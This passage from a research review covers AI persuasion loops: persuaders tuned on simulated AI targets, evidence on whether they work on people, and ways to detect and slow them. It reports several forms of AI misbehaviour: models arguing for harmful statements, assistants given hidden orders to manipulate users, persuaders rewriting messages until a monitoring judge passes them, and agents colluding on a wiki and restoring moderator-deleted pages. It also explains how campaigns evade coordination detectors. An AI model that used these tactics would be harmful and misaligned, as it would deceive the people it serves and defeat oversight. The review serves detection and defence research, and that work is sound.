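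If real platforms work like this, language models could be most dangerous because they make fake accounts worth following. An agent that chats pleasantly about football could collect followers without getting better at political argument. But Lou and colleagues measured the quality of what simulated users saw and shared, and those users have no opinions to change.

### Is more output more influence?

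Sceptics argue that producing propaganda was never the hard part of an influence campaign. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. For a post to have a lasting effect, a platform has to show it to people, who then have to read it, believe it and keep believing it. Automation makes posts cheaper to produce but doesn't guarantee any of these later steps.

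Several campaigns in Meta's report seem to have failed early in that sequence. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with its own index of national sovereignty. It used AI to generate photos, videos, biographies and research articles for the institute's fake staff, and spent about $6,400 on ads. Only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 200 its Instagram accounts. Meta says it usually blocks Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, although it has an interest in making its defences look effective.

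Even the larger figures don't measure influence. About 248,000 accounts followed the Israeli network on Instagram, but Meta doesn't say how many belonged to real people, and nobody has reported whether those people changed their minds. The best-known measurement of influence is still that of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and it found no effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the 2016 operation depended on human staff, so its failure to persuade is weak evidence about a campaign that can talk to each user individually and run all year. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. Some operators may want to be caught, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. Harassment can also work without persuading anyone, if it makes a journalist stop writing about a subject.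 Menczer adds that researchers have lost access to the platform data they would need to detect such campaigns.

These are good reasons not to treat the 2016 result as a forecast, but they don't include a measured effect. The argument about distrust is also hard to test, because if both persuasion and exposure count as success, almost no outcome would count as failure. The claim about harassment is easier to check, since researchers could compare how much targeted and untargeted journalists publish.

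Platforms could measure a campaign's effect on opinion better than anyone else. Before removing a network, a platform could find users who had seen its posts largely by chance, then survey those users and similar ones who hadn't. The 2026 campaigns show that agents have made propaganda cheaper to produce, but without such evidence it is unclear whether it has become more persuasive.

### Propaganda written for machines

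An operator can also write for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for the language models behind chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, does this, because it duplicates articles across hundreds of domains and its sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors. This is a reasonable guess, but a low-budget operation that had failed to find readers would look much the same.

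The text could reach a chatbot through training or through search. Schroeder and colleagues emphasise training, and warn that false stories will "calcify in model weights" the next time developers retrain their models. Graf and colleagues' small models picked up a planted slant, though later fine-tuning weakened it. Meta says it filters content from known influence operations out of its training data, but that wouldn't catch a network nobody had identified.

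Search works faster, because a chatbot can read a page soon after it goes online. The *LLMs grooming or data voids?* audit supports a limited version of this concern, since it attributed most of the Kremlin-linked answers to a shortage of reliable sources rather than to grooming. That finding offers little reassurance if an operator can choose the topic. The operator could invent a scandal about an obscure official and publish a hundred articles before any reputable outlet had a reason to write about it.

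A campaign aimed at chatbots would also be much easier to automate fully than one aimed at people. An agent could publish some pages, ask a chatbot the same question every day, and rewrite the pages until the answer changed. The question would serve as a belief probe that, unlike a poll of voters, costs almost nothing and returns a result in seconds. There is no public evidence that anyone has built this loop, but agents already have the capabilities it requires.

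## Does persuasion tuned on AI targets work on people?

Persuasion tuned on AI targets probably works on people to some extent, but no large study appears to have tested this. In El and Zou's small test, people chose the product descriptions written by a model tuned on a simulated audience in 56% of cases. The systems that have done best at changing people's opinions used methods that researchers had developed on people.

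Training a persuasion tool on AI models would be far faster than training it on people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations with people to train one such tool. At the study's average of nine minutes each, that is about 8,400 hours. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining agents completed 1,024 negotiations in a single training step. If the skill carries over to people, a persuasion loop could refine its messages on models and use them on people only once they worked.

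The evidence here covers one part of a loop, the target's response, and mostly compares how people and simulated targets respond.

### Do the same arguments convince models and people?

Persuasion tuned on AI targets works only partly on people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged whether each reply changed "their" view.

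GPT-5.5 matched the real outcome most often, but only about 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers report this as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.589 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.178$$

The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters. This may mean they share preferences that people don't have. But a good reply can also fail because the poster never read it, and such chance events would lower every model's agreement with the posters. It would help to know how well other people can predict the same outcomes.

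The study's comparison of individual features is more useful. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | No clear effect |
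| "We" and "our" | No clear effect | 0.90 |

A persuader that practised on these models would learn to write at length and add links, which should help it persuade people too. It would also learn to stick to the target's vocabulary, which might make it slightly less convincing to people.

### A simulated target with structured beliefs

Better simulations might avoid some of these differences. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared three simulated targets. The first was an ordinary language model with a starting opinion, and the second also had a map of related beliefs in its instructions. The third stored its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities, and used a language model only to interpret messages and write replies.

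To build the network for the claim "Social media are making people stupid," a language model proposes four related beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention spans, and links them to each other and to the claim. Another model scores every combination of true and false for the claim and the four beliefs. The researchers use these scores to calculate how likely a person is to accept the claim given each combination of related beliefs.

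When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments. Each argument gets a support score *p*, which is above 0.5 if it favours the persuader's side, and a relevance *r* to each belief. It also gets a strength φ (phi), based on its use of logic, emotion and authority and on which of these the simulated person responds to. For an argument on the persuader's side, the software calculates

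$$u = 2(p - 0.5), \qquad f = \frac{\phi\, r}{3}, \qquad LR = 1 + f u$$

and multiplies the odds of the belief by *LR*. An argument for the other side divides the odds by 1 + *f*|*u*| instead.

Suppose the target assigns a 40% probability to the belief that short videos reduce attention spans, and receives an argument with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4. Then *u* is 0.8 and *LR* is 1.32. The odds rise from 0.67 to 0.88, a probability of about 47%. If the target accepts the main claim with a probability of 70% when it holds this belief and 30% when it doesn't, the probability that it accepts the claim rises from 46% to about 49%. A language model then writes a reply that reflects the new beliefs.

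The researchers also tested each target with a persuader that made no argument. In every turn it wrote "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. The two language-model targets moved 0.076 and 0.098 more on a 0-to-1 scale in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, while the Bayesian target moved 0.069 less. In one example about internet censorship, an ordinary model's score stayed at 0.03 with GPT-5 but rose from 0.03 to 0.92 with the repeated sentence.

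This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that repetition alone could flip models' correct answers. But the Bayesian target's resistance is partly built in, because a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority and should get a low strength score. Moore and colleagues didn't test the repeated sentence on people, so they assume that people would resist it.

### The choice of simulator can change the winner

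The researchers then ranked the repeated sentence against five persuaders: GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sentence, a one-line template, came first with the language-model target that had the belief map, second with the ordinary language-model target and last with the Bayesian target. Anyone who used the belief-map target to choose a persuader would therefore have picked the template over all five models.

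It is less clear that the Bayesian target predicts people better. GPT-5.4 rated the Bayesian target's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the other two targets, but these ratings come from one language model and measure only how human the conversations look. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the simulators the starting beliefs of 84 real participants and compared the results with what people with similar beliefs had done. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for each of the other two. The test used only one claim, and the researchers treat the result as a pilot.

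Real people also varied a lot. Of the 84 participants, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, then drifted partway back. A simulator that reproduces only the average would mislead a persuader about both groups.

### Targets based on theories of human judgement

Another approach is to train against targets that make different kinds of mistake. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* takes its targets' rules from psychology and economics. Some targets follow Bayes' rule, some give too much weight to their first opinion, and some discount evidence that contradicts what they want to believe. One of the more flexible rules, Grether's α–β model, can be written for a yes/no question as

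$$\text{new odds} = (\text{evidence ratio})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

The evidence ratio is how much more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. With α and β both at 1, this is Bayes' rule. A juror who starts at 20% and hears evidence with a ratio of 6 should move to 60%. If β is 0.5, the juror underreacts and reaches 38%, and if β is 2, the juror overreacts and reaches 90%.

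Large models could roughly follow such rules from instructions, but small ones could not. The researchers therefore trained three small models, rewarding them for answers close to the one the rule gives. The training cut the models' average error by 26.5% on settings outside the training range.

Persuaders trained against a mixture of these target types achieved 2.5–12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian targets, including when the new target was GPT-5-mini. Training against varied targets seems to make a persuader less dependent on how any one target responds. But GPT-5-mini is also a model, so this doesn't show that the gain extends to people.

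The researchers compared their simulated courts with human decisions in 56,623 Old Bailey cases. For the stronger models, the rules matched the verdicts about 4.7–9.1% better than descriptions of a judge's persona did. Part of this gain may come from the fitting, because the researchers estimated each court's settings from its own verdicts. A good match to historical verdicts also doesn't show how a person today would respond to a chatbot.

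### What makes conversational AI persuasive to people?

AI models persuade people mostly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

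Models instructed to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than one point. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a single written message.

The researchers tuned some of these models on people's reactions. They fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points was too small to distinguish from chance. A reward model worked better. This was a version of GPT-4o trained on the 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points on average for the open models, but only 0.6 for commercial models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama went from about 6 points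 to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

False claims don't seem to have caused the gains. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces as many relevant facts as it can may run out of true ones.

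A smaller study found almost the opposite pattern for training methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. A model fine-tuned on arguments that people had rated changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than its earlier version, which was trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. The conspiracy model is a weak baseline. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, so the experiment may have been poor at detecting persuasion. Both studies tuned their models on human data, so neither shows how persuasive a model would become by practising on AI targets.

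### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had no special persuasion training. For the political issues, the researchers gave them the information strategy that had worked best on people in the 2025 study.

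The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion on British policy issues, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
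| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's unrestricted messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second. With the limit, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The limit changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

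In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI again used a strategy that had worked on people in an earlier study.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign might have to keep talking to people, but outside a paid study most people may not want a 14-minute political conversation with a chatbot.

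### General skill or quirks of models?

Practice on models probably teaches some tactics that work on people and some that don't. For example, in Zhao and colleagues' test, meaningless padding persuaded a small model nearly as well as reasoning did. People also respond to longer messages, but in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. A persuader that had learned to add padding would probably do poorly with people, while one that had learned to make more claims might do well.

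The Old Bailey prosecutor's invented evidence might also work on people, at least when they can't check it. The participants were poor at spotting false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that it had lied. But telling Llama to fabricate didn't improve it, which suggests that invention helps mainly by supplying more claims.

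The reward model from the 2025 study may be the best evidence that a machine can stand in for people. It is a language model that makes predictions without needing a person to respond each time, and choosing replies by those predictions did change people's minds. It worked because it had learned from human reactions, unlike an ordinary model playing a juror. People would have to supply the initial data and perhaps update it occasionally, but they wouldn't have to join every round of practice.

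Picking the best of 12 drafts is also mild optimisation. A persuader trained for thousands of steps against the same reward model might find messages that score well but don't persuade people.

### How to test the transfer

Researchers could train copies of one open model against different targets: an ordinary language model, a mixture of structured targets, and a reward model built from human conversations. An untrained copy would serve as the baseline. Each copy would then argue the same new issues with people and with models it had never met. The share of the gain that carries over is

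$$T = \frac{H_{\text{trained}} - H_{\text{untrained}}}{M_{\text{trained}} - M_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where *H* is the average belief shift in people and *M* is the average shift in the new models, both on the same scale. If training adds 20 points with new models and 2 with people, *T* is 0.1, so most of the gain comes from quirks that models share. A value near 1 would point to general skill. If the gain appears only with the training target, the persuader has learned that one model's quirks, and *T* would mean little.

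The researchers should also test copies of the persuader saved at several points in training. It might learn general skills first and the models' quirks later, in which case its results with people would level off or fall while its results with models kept improving. Someone running a persuasion loop could then use a fairly small trial on people to find the peak and stop training there, so a low *T* at the end of training wouldn't make the method harmless.

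About 1,000 conversations per copy would be a reasonable minimum. Hackenburg and colleagues had a margin of error of about 1.5 points with groups of that size, so detecting a gain as small as the reward model's 2.3 points would take more conversations. Counting the words, claims and false claims in each message would help show which habits had carried over.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) is a precedent for testing persuaders on the same task with both bots and people. Its persuaders first faced a bot that responded rationally, then people playing someone with assigned values. When persuaders had to work out the bot's values for themselves, humans did better than language models. But people may also respond to appeals to emotion or authority that don't affect a rational bot, so a persuader that fails against bots could still succeed with people.

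## How could a persuasion loop be detected?

The most direct way to detect a persuasion loop would be to show that a persuader's messages change in response to its targets' replies, and faster than people could revise them. This requires records that operators of agent systems can keep but outsiders usually can't get. No published detector appears to check for this pattern. Existing tools flag manipulative messages or accounts that behave too much alike. Each covers only part of a loop, and an adaptive persuader can evade most of them.

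### A single message

The simplest check is whether a message is an attempt to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *It's the Thought that Counts*, a study at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They told models from 2024 and 2025 to argue for 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for violence, with a simulated user who disagreed. After each message, GPT-4o read the conversation and classified whether the latest message was an attempt to persuade.

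Three researchers labelled a sample of the messages by hand, leaving out refusals because those were too easy to label. GPT-4o matched their majority label 84% of the time overall and 77% on clearly harmful topics. The researchers often disagreed about how to label messages on harmless facts, where informing and persuading look much the same.

GPT-4o was far worse at judging how strongly a message was meant to persuade. When it had to guess the intensity persuaders had aimed for, its accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a 100-step scale.

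The test is most useful for finding which models would act as persuaders when asked. GPT-4o argued for clearly harmful statements in 59 of 100 cases, although it always refused to help with the same acts directly. Developers can partly fix this. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the researchers contacted Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme positions.

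Most attempts to persuade are legitimate, though, which limits the test's use as a detector. A purchasing agent receives sales pitches all day, so a warning about each one wouldn't help it. The test would work better where persuasion is unexpected, such as between two agents that are meant to be fixing code. Even there, a persuader could spread its case over several messages that each look like plain information. It could also start with questions, as the persuader that Liu and colleagues trained learned to do.

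### A whole conversation

A judge that reads the whole conversation can look for manipulation itself. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a hackathon project, tested such judges. AI assistants advised simulated users on eight kinds of decision, such as what to have for lunch or whether to move abroad. About a fifth of the assistants had instructions to steer the user toward a choice that went against the user's goals. The judge first summarised each side's apparent goals, then used the summaries to decide whether the assistant was manipulative.

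When the judge had to answer yes or no, it missed 73% of the manipulative assistants. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 6,520 honest ones, which the paper's abstract rounds down to "zero false positives". The researchers then asked for a score from 0 to 10 and set the threshold at 2. This cut the misses to 20% but raised the false alarms to 129, or 2%. They chose that threshold because it performed best, apparently on the same conversations, so the error rates would probably be worse on new ones.

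Nearly half of the 129 false alarms came from one topic, whether to report unethical behaviour at work. An honest adviser has to mention the risk of retaliation, which a manipulative one would also bring up to scare the user.

The judge was also worse at detecting manipulation by the more successful assistants. It gave lower manipulation scores to assistants that planned their approach in advance than to those that improvised. But in the longer conversations, simulated users accepted the planners' advice 36% of the time, compared with 6% for the improvisers.

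Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, used GPT-4o to score 15 manipulation strategies in conversations with 13 models. People also scored 1,680 of the conversations. The correlation between the human and GPT-4o scores was 0.459 after adjustment for how harshly each person marked, so one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, though the researchers call this strong evidence that GPT-4o is a reliable judge. The human scores also varied a lot from person to person, which may explain some of the disagreement with GPT-4o.

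Unlike an ordinary monitor, this judge could read the model's private reasoning and was prompted to expect manipulation. Its instructions included "Do not give 0 lightly" and required it to count even one extra sympathetic sentence. Scoring this strict may be fine for comparing models, but it would flag a great deal of politeness in ordinary conversations.

Detection is harder when the persuader adapts. If it can see a judge's verdicts or run a similar judge itself, it can keep rewriting a message until the message passes. Training against a judge, as Wei and colleagues did with their auditor, carries the same risk.

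### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Let π be the share of conversations that are manipulative, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of honest conversations that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged conversation really is manipulative is

$$P(\text{manipulative} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

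Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that the judges' error rates stay as Pi and colleagues measured them. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be as follows:

| | Yes/no judge | Scoring judge |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations caught, out of 100 | 27 | 80 |
| Honest conversations flagged, out of 99,900 | 230 | About 2,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 10% | 4% |

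In the study itself, 90% of the scoring judge's flags were correct, but only because almost a fifth of the assistants were manipulative.

An operator can do much better by judging each agent on several conversations rather than one. Suppose it checks 20 conversations per agent and investigates any agent flagged in at least five. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the operator would investigate about four in every 100,000 honest agents and almost every agent that always manipulates.

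But the mistakes probably aren't independent. An honest agent that only gives advice about reporting misconduct at work would face the 7.4% false-alarm rate for that topic and reach five flags about one time in 75. A persuader could also stay below the limit by manipulating in only one conversation out of 20.

### How researchers found fox8

Network detectors flag accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. In theory this works even if every message looks innocent, but the best-known botnet run by language models was discovered because of a mistake.

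Filippo Menczer described in Salon how his team discovered the fox8 botnet in 2023. The operators had used ChatGPT to write posts and hadn't filtered the output. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT refused, and the bot sometimes posted the refusal, including the words "As an AI language model". Posts like these led the team to the network.

Botometer, the team's own tool for detecting bots, couldn't tell the fox8 accounts from people. AI models trained to recognise machine-written text also failed. Menczer doesn't fully explain why, but a detector trained on crude bots would probably miss an account that holds realistic conversations.

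Menczer thinks fox8 was "only the tip of the iceberg", since a better programmer would have filtered out the refusals. He may well be right, but a search for careless botnets can't show how many careful ones exist. The search would also be hard to repeat now that academics have lost their free access to X's data.

### Testing detectors on a planted campaign

Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform belong to a campaign, so they can't easily measure what a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) got around this by planting their own campaigns in a copy of real data. They collected about a million messages from 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They then added 5 to 20 fake channels, run by a language model, to this copy and posted nothing on Telegram itself. Each fake channel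 published ten ordinary posts a day, plus either one or four that pushed an invented story.

The table shows how often each of the five detectors ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real channel. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Easy campaign | Result | Harder campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
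| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No links | No use |
| Timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Story names an organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague story with no names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vague story | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can defeat the first three detectors at almost no cost. The last one is much tougher. It turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can match a paraphrase or even an English post with its Russian translation. For channels *i* and *j*, it counts the pairs of matching posts *c* and adjusts for the number of posts *n* that each channel publishes:

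$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

Two news channels with 5,000 posts each and 200 matches score 0.04, while two small channels with 200 posts each and 50 matches score 0.25. Without the adjustment for number of posts, the news channels would look more suspicious because they cover the same events.

The formula also shows why a quiet campaign is hard to find. If a channel has ten ordinary posts, four campaign posts make up 29% of its output, but a single one makes up only 9%. Real channels far outnumbered fake ones, so even with results of 0.87 and 0.94 for quiet campaigns, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 30.

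The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of the alternative-geopolitics channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same sources resemble a campaign. A platform that automatically acted on these flags would silence some communities far more than others.

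Detection still has some value here, since the operator had to give up three-quarters of its campaign posts to hide, though it could make up for that with more channels or more time. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable (2026)* lists persistence among the properties that make steering by AI agents hard to detect, and a campaign that can run indefinitely can keep its activity low. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. They see detection as a way to raise an attacker's costs and don't expect it to be foolproof.

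### When every account is an AI

Coordination detectors may be nearly useless in a network made up only of AI agents. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model played 100 of the channels, and ran three campaigns inside it. Every detector failed, including the meaning-based one, which had scored perfectly on the same kind of campaign in the real data but scored between 0.57 and 0.61 in the simulation.

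This was partly because the fake channels published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which diluted the campaign. The bigger problem was that the innocent channels already looked coordinated. They all ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, and the typical channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data.

Company networks of agents could have the same problem, as could social media if more people let AI write their posts. In a small example from the Hugging Face attack, two copies of one model independently thought of setting up a mailbox. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior (2026)* calls it essential to distinguish intentional coordination from patterns that emerge by themselves. When the agents are copies of one model, similar behavior alone isn't enough to show that they coordinated intentionally.

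The detector's second kind of mistake in the simulation was to flag the campaign's targets as members of it. In some runs, the researchers let a few innocent channels read the campaign's posts. Between 10 and 15 innocent channels then began to repeat the invented story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them. No innocent channels repeated the story in the runs where they couldn't see the campaign.

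### Tracing influence over time

To separate a campaign from the channels it has persuaded, an investigator needs to know who said something first and who had read it. Telegram records part of this, because each forwarded post carries the identity of the original, which lets researchers trace its path. But a map of forwards would have missed nearly all of the influence in the simulation, where innocent channels forwarded the campaign's posts no more than five times per run and published between 24 and 50 posts of their own that restated the story.

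Records of what each agent read would supply the missing information. The operator of an agent system can log every message that enters an agent's context, what the agent did next, and any change to its notes or instructions. If agent C adopts a position, the operator can find possible paths back to the source by listing everyone whose messages C had read by then and repeating the search for each of them. In Microsoft's test, Bob could see only Charlie's questions, but a log that covered both agents would have shown who sent Charlie.

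A possible path is still not proof of influence. Operators have an unusual advantage here, because they can run an agent again from the same point with one message removed. If *b* is the agent's score on a belief probe, the effect of message *m* is

$$\text{effect}(m) = b_{\text{with } m} - b_{\text{without } m}$$

averaged over many runs. This could miss messages that repeat each other. If three agents make the same argument, removing one of them may change nothing, even though the argument decided the matter. The operator would have to remove whole groups of messages.

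Regular probes would help show when to investigate, because agents' own posts rarely reveal that their views have shifted. An operator could ask every agent the same questions each hour, using temporary copies of the conversations as Liu and colleagues did. The operator would also need comparison agents that hadn't read the suspicious messages, because a news story can change every agent's views at once. Kowal and colleagues' software can track beliefs turn by turn, but they didn't use this option in their results, and no published study seems to have tested repeated probes as an alarm. A persuader that knew the questions could avoid the beliefs they cover and target related beliefs or the agent's actions instead.

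### What an incomplete log can do

Even a careful analyst can misread logs. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examined a public record of thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models. In mid-2026, the agents took over a small German wiki and used it to pass one another answers to research tasks. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

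Murtuza first tested whether different agents edited the same page at around the same time more often than chance would predict. The standard method is to shuffle the agents' names many times and compare the real count with the shuffled counts. The result looked highly significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. But the data already excluded pairs of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as coordination and no shuffle could have produced more.

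The corrected test gave the opposite result. Agents mostly made several edits in a row to their own pages, and edits by different agents were less clustered than chance would predict. Yet the agents were clearly cooperating, and almost a third of their edits used words about passing on answers. Murtuza's first keyword search had found only 33 such edits, because it looked for words like "message" and "reply" while the agents wrote "relay" and "cohort". After reading the posts, Murtuza changed the keywords and found 4,320.

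The most useful evidence came from one log field that linked an edit to the deletion it reversed. A volunteer moderator had been deleting the agents' pages, and this field tied 62 pages restored by 53 agents to specific deletions. Few logs record so clearly what an action was responding to. Other entries had no page or agent attached, so nobody could connect them to anything.

Outsiders can usually see what an account posted but not what it read, and neither the platform nor the public can see an agent's notes. A company that runs both sides of a conversation could collect the full record, but if a supplier's agent persuades a retailer's agent, each company holds only half of it.

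### What would identify a loop?

One sign of a persuasion loop is that replies from some targets change what the persuader sends to others. For example, if buyers in one city respond well to a claim about scarcity, and buyers everywhere then start to receive that claim, something has learned from the result. A change of message only to the person who replied is a weaker sign and is not enough, because any chatbot responds to what people say.

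The speed of the change would then show whether people were involved. Fast activity alone proves little, because one forward in ten in the real Telegram data came within about two minutes of the original post, and advertising software can already switch between prepared ads in moments. Revising an argument takes people much longer. If hundreds of accounts adopt newly written arguments within minutes of the replies, at every hour of the day, probably no one is approving them.

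An operator could hide this by adding delays, but would lose much of the advantage of automation, because a loop that applies its results only the next morning is about as fast as an ordinary marketing department.

A platform could also test for a loop without access to the persuader's records. Each week, it would pick an argument at random, such as one about cost or safety, and have all its test accounts respond warmly to it. It would then check whether new accounts that had never replied to anything began to receive that argument more often. Because the argument is chosen at random, news events couldn't explain consistent increases. The test accounts would need to supply enough of the persuader's feedback to affect it, and the persuader might learn to ignore accounts that looked artificial.

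The company that runs the persuader wouldn't need any of this, because it could compare the persuader's instructions, notes and weights before and after each batch of replies, and see what score the system was using to choose between messages. But the company might not want to look, since a persuader that has learned to manipulate may also sell the most.

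## What could slow or stop a persuasion loop?

The best-supported measure is a second model that reads the conversation and privately warns the target. In a 2026 trial with people, these warnings cut a manipulative AI's success rate by more than half, but that AI had not been retrained to get around them. Delays could slow a loop regardless of what its messages say, but the support for them comes mainly from calculations. The law mostly protects people, so it does little when the target is another agent.

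A measure can act on the target, the channel that carries the messages, the feedback the persuader learns from, or the incentives of whoever runs the persuader. In the table, "tested" means researchers saw the measure work with people or live agents, and "simulated" means they tried it only in experiments between models.

| Measure | Where it acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A second model that warns the target | Target | Tested and simulated |
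| Instructions to be sceptical | Target | Simulated |
| Training to weigh good and bad arguments | Target | Simulated |
| Less trust in stubborn or inaccurate agents | Channel | Simulated |
| Holding each message for a time | Channel | Proposed |
| Caps on use | Channel | Tested once, by accident |
| Human approval of costly steps | Channel | Proposed |
| Verified identity for agents | Channel | Proposed |
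| Hidden or delayed engagement data | Feedback | Proposed |
| Penalties for misconduct during training | Feedback | Simulated |
| No payment for fake engagement | Incentives | Proposed |

### A private adviser for the target

Wachowiak and colleagues call their second model a warden. After each message from the persuader, the warden either sends the target a short private note or stays silent. It can't see the persuader's private reasoning, and it can't block or change a message. The target makes the final decision.

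The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each had four conversations with an AI that was supposed to help them make a decision. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person toward an investment fund with a high broker fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Only some participants had a warden. The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model with no special training for the job.

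Participants made the choice the persuader wanted in 65.4% of the manipulative conversations without a warden and 30.4% of those with one. Both figures include people who would have made that choice anyway, so 65.4% overstates how often the manipulation worked, but this doesn't explain the 35-point difference.

| Decision | Fall in the persuader's success | What the warden did to honest conversations |
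|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | 45 points | It sometimes treated advice about expected returns as manipulation |
| Which folders a coding agent may open | 39 points | People offered single files instead of a whole folder |
| Which strategy to pitch to a board | 38 points | People chose the better strategy more often |
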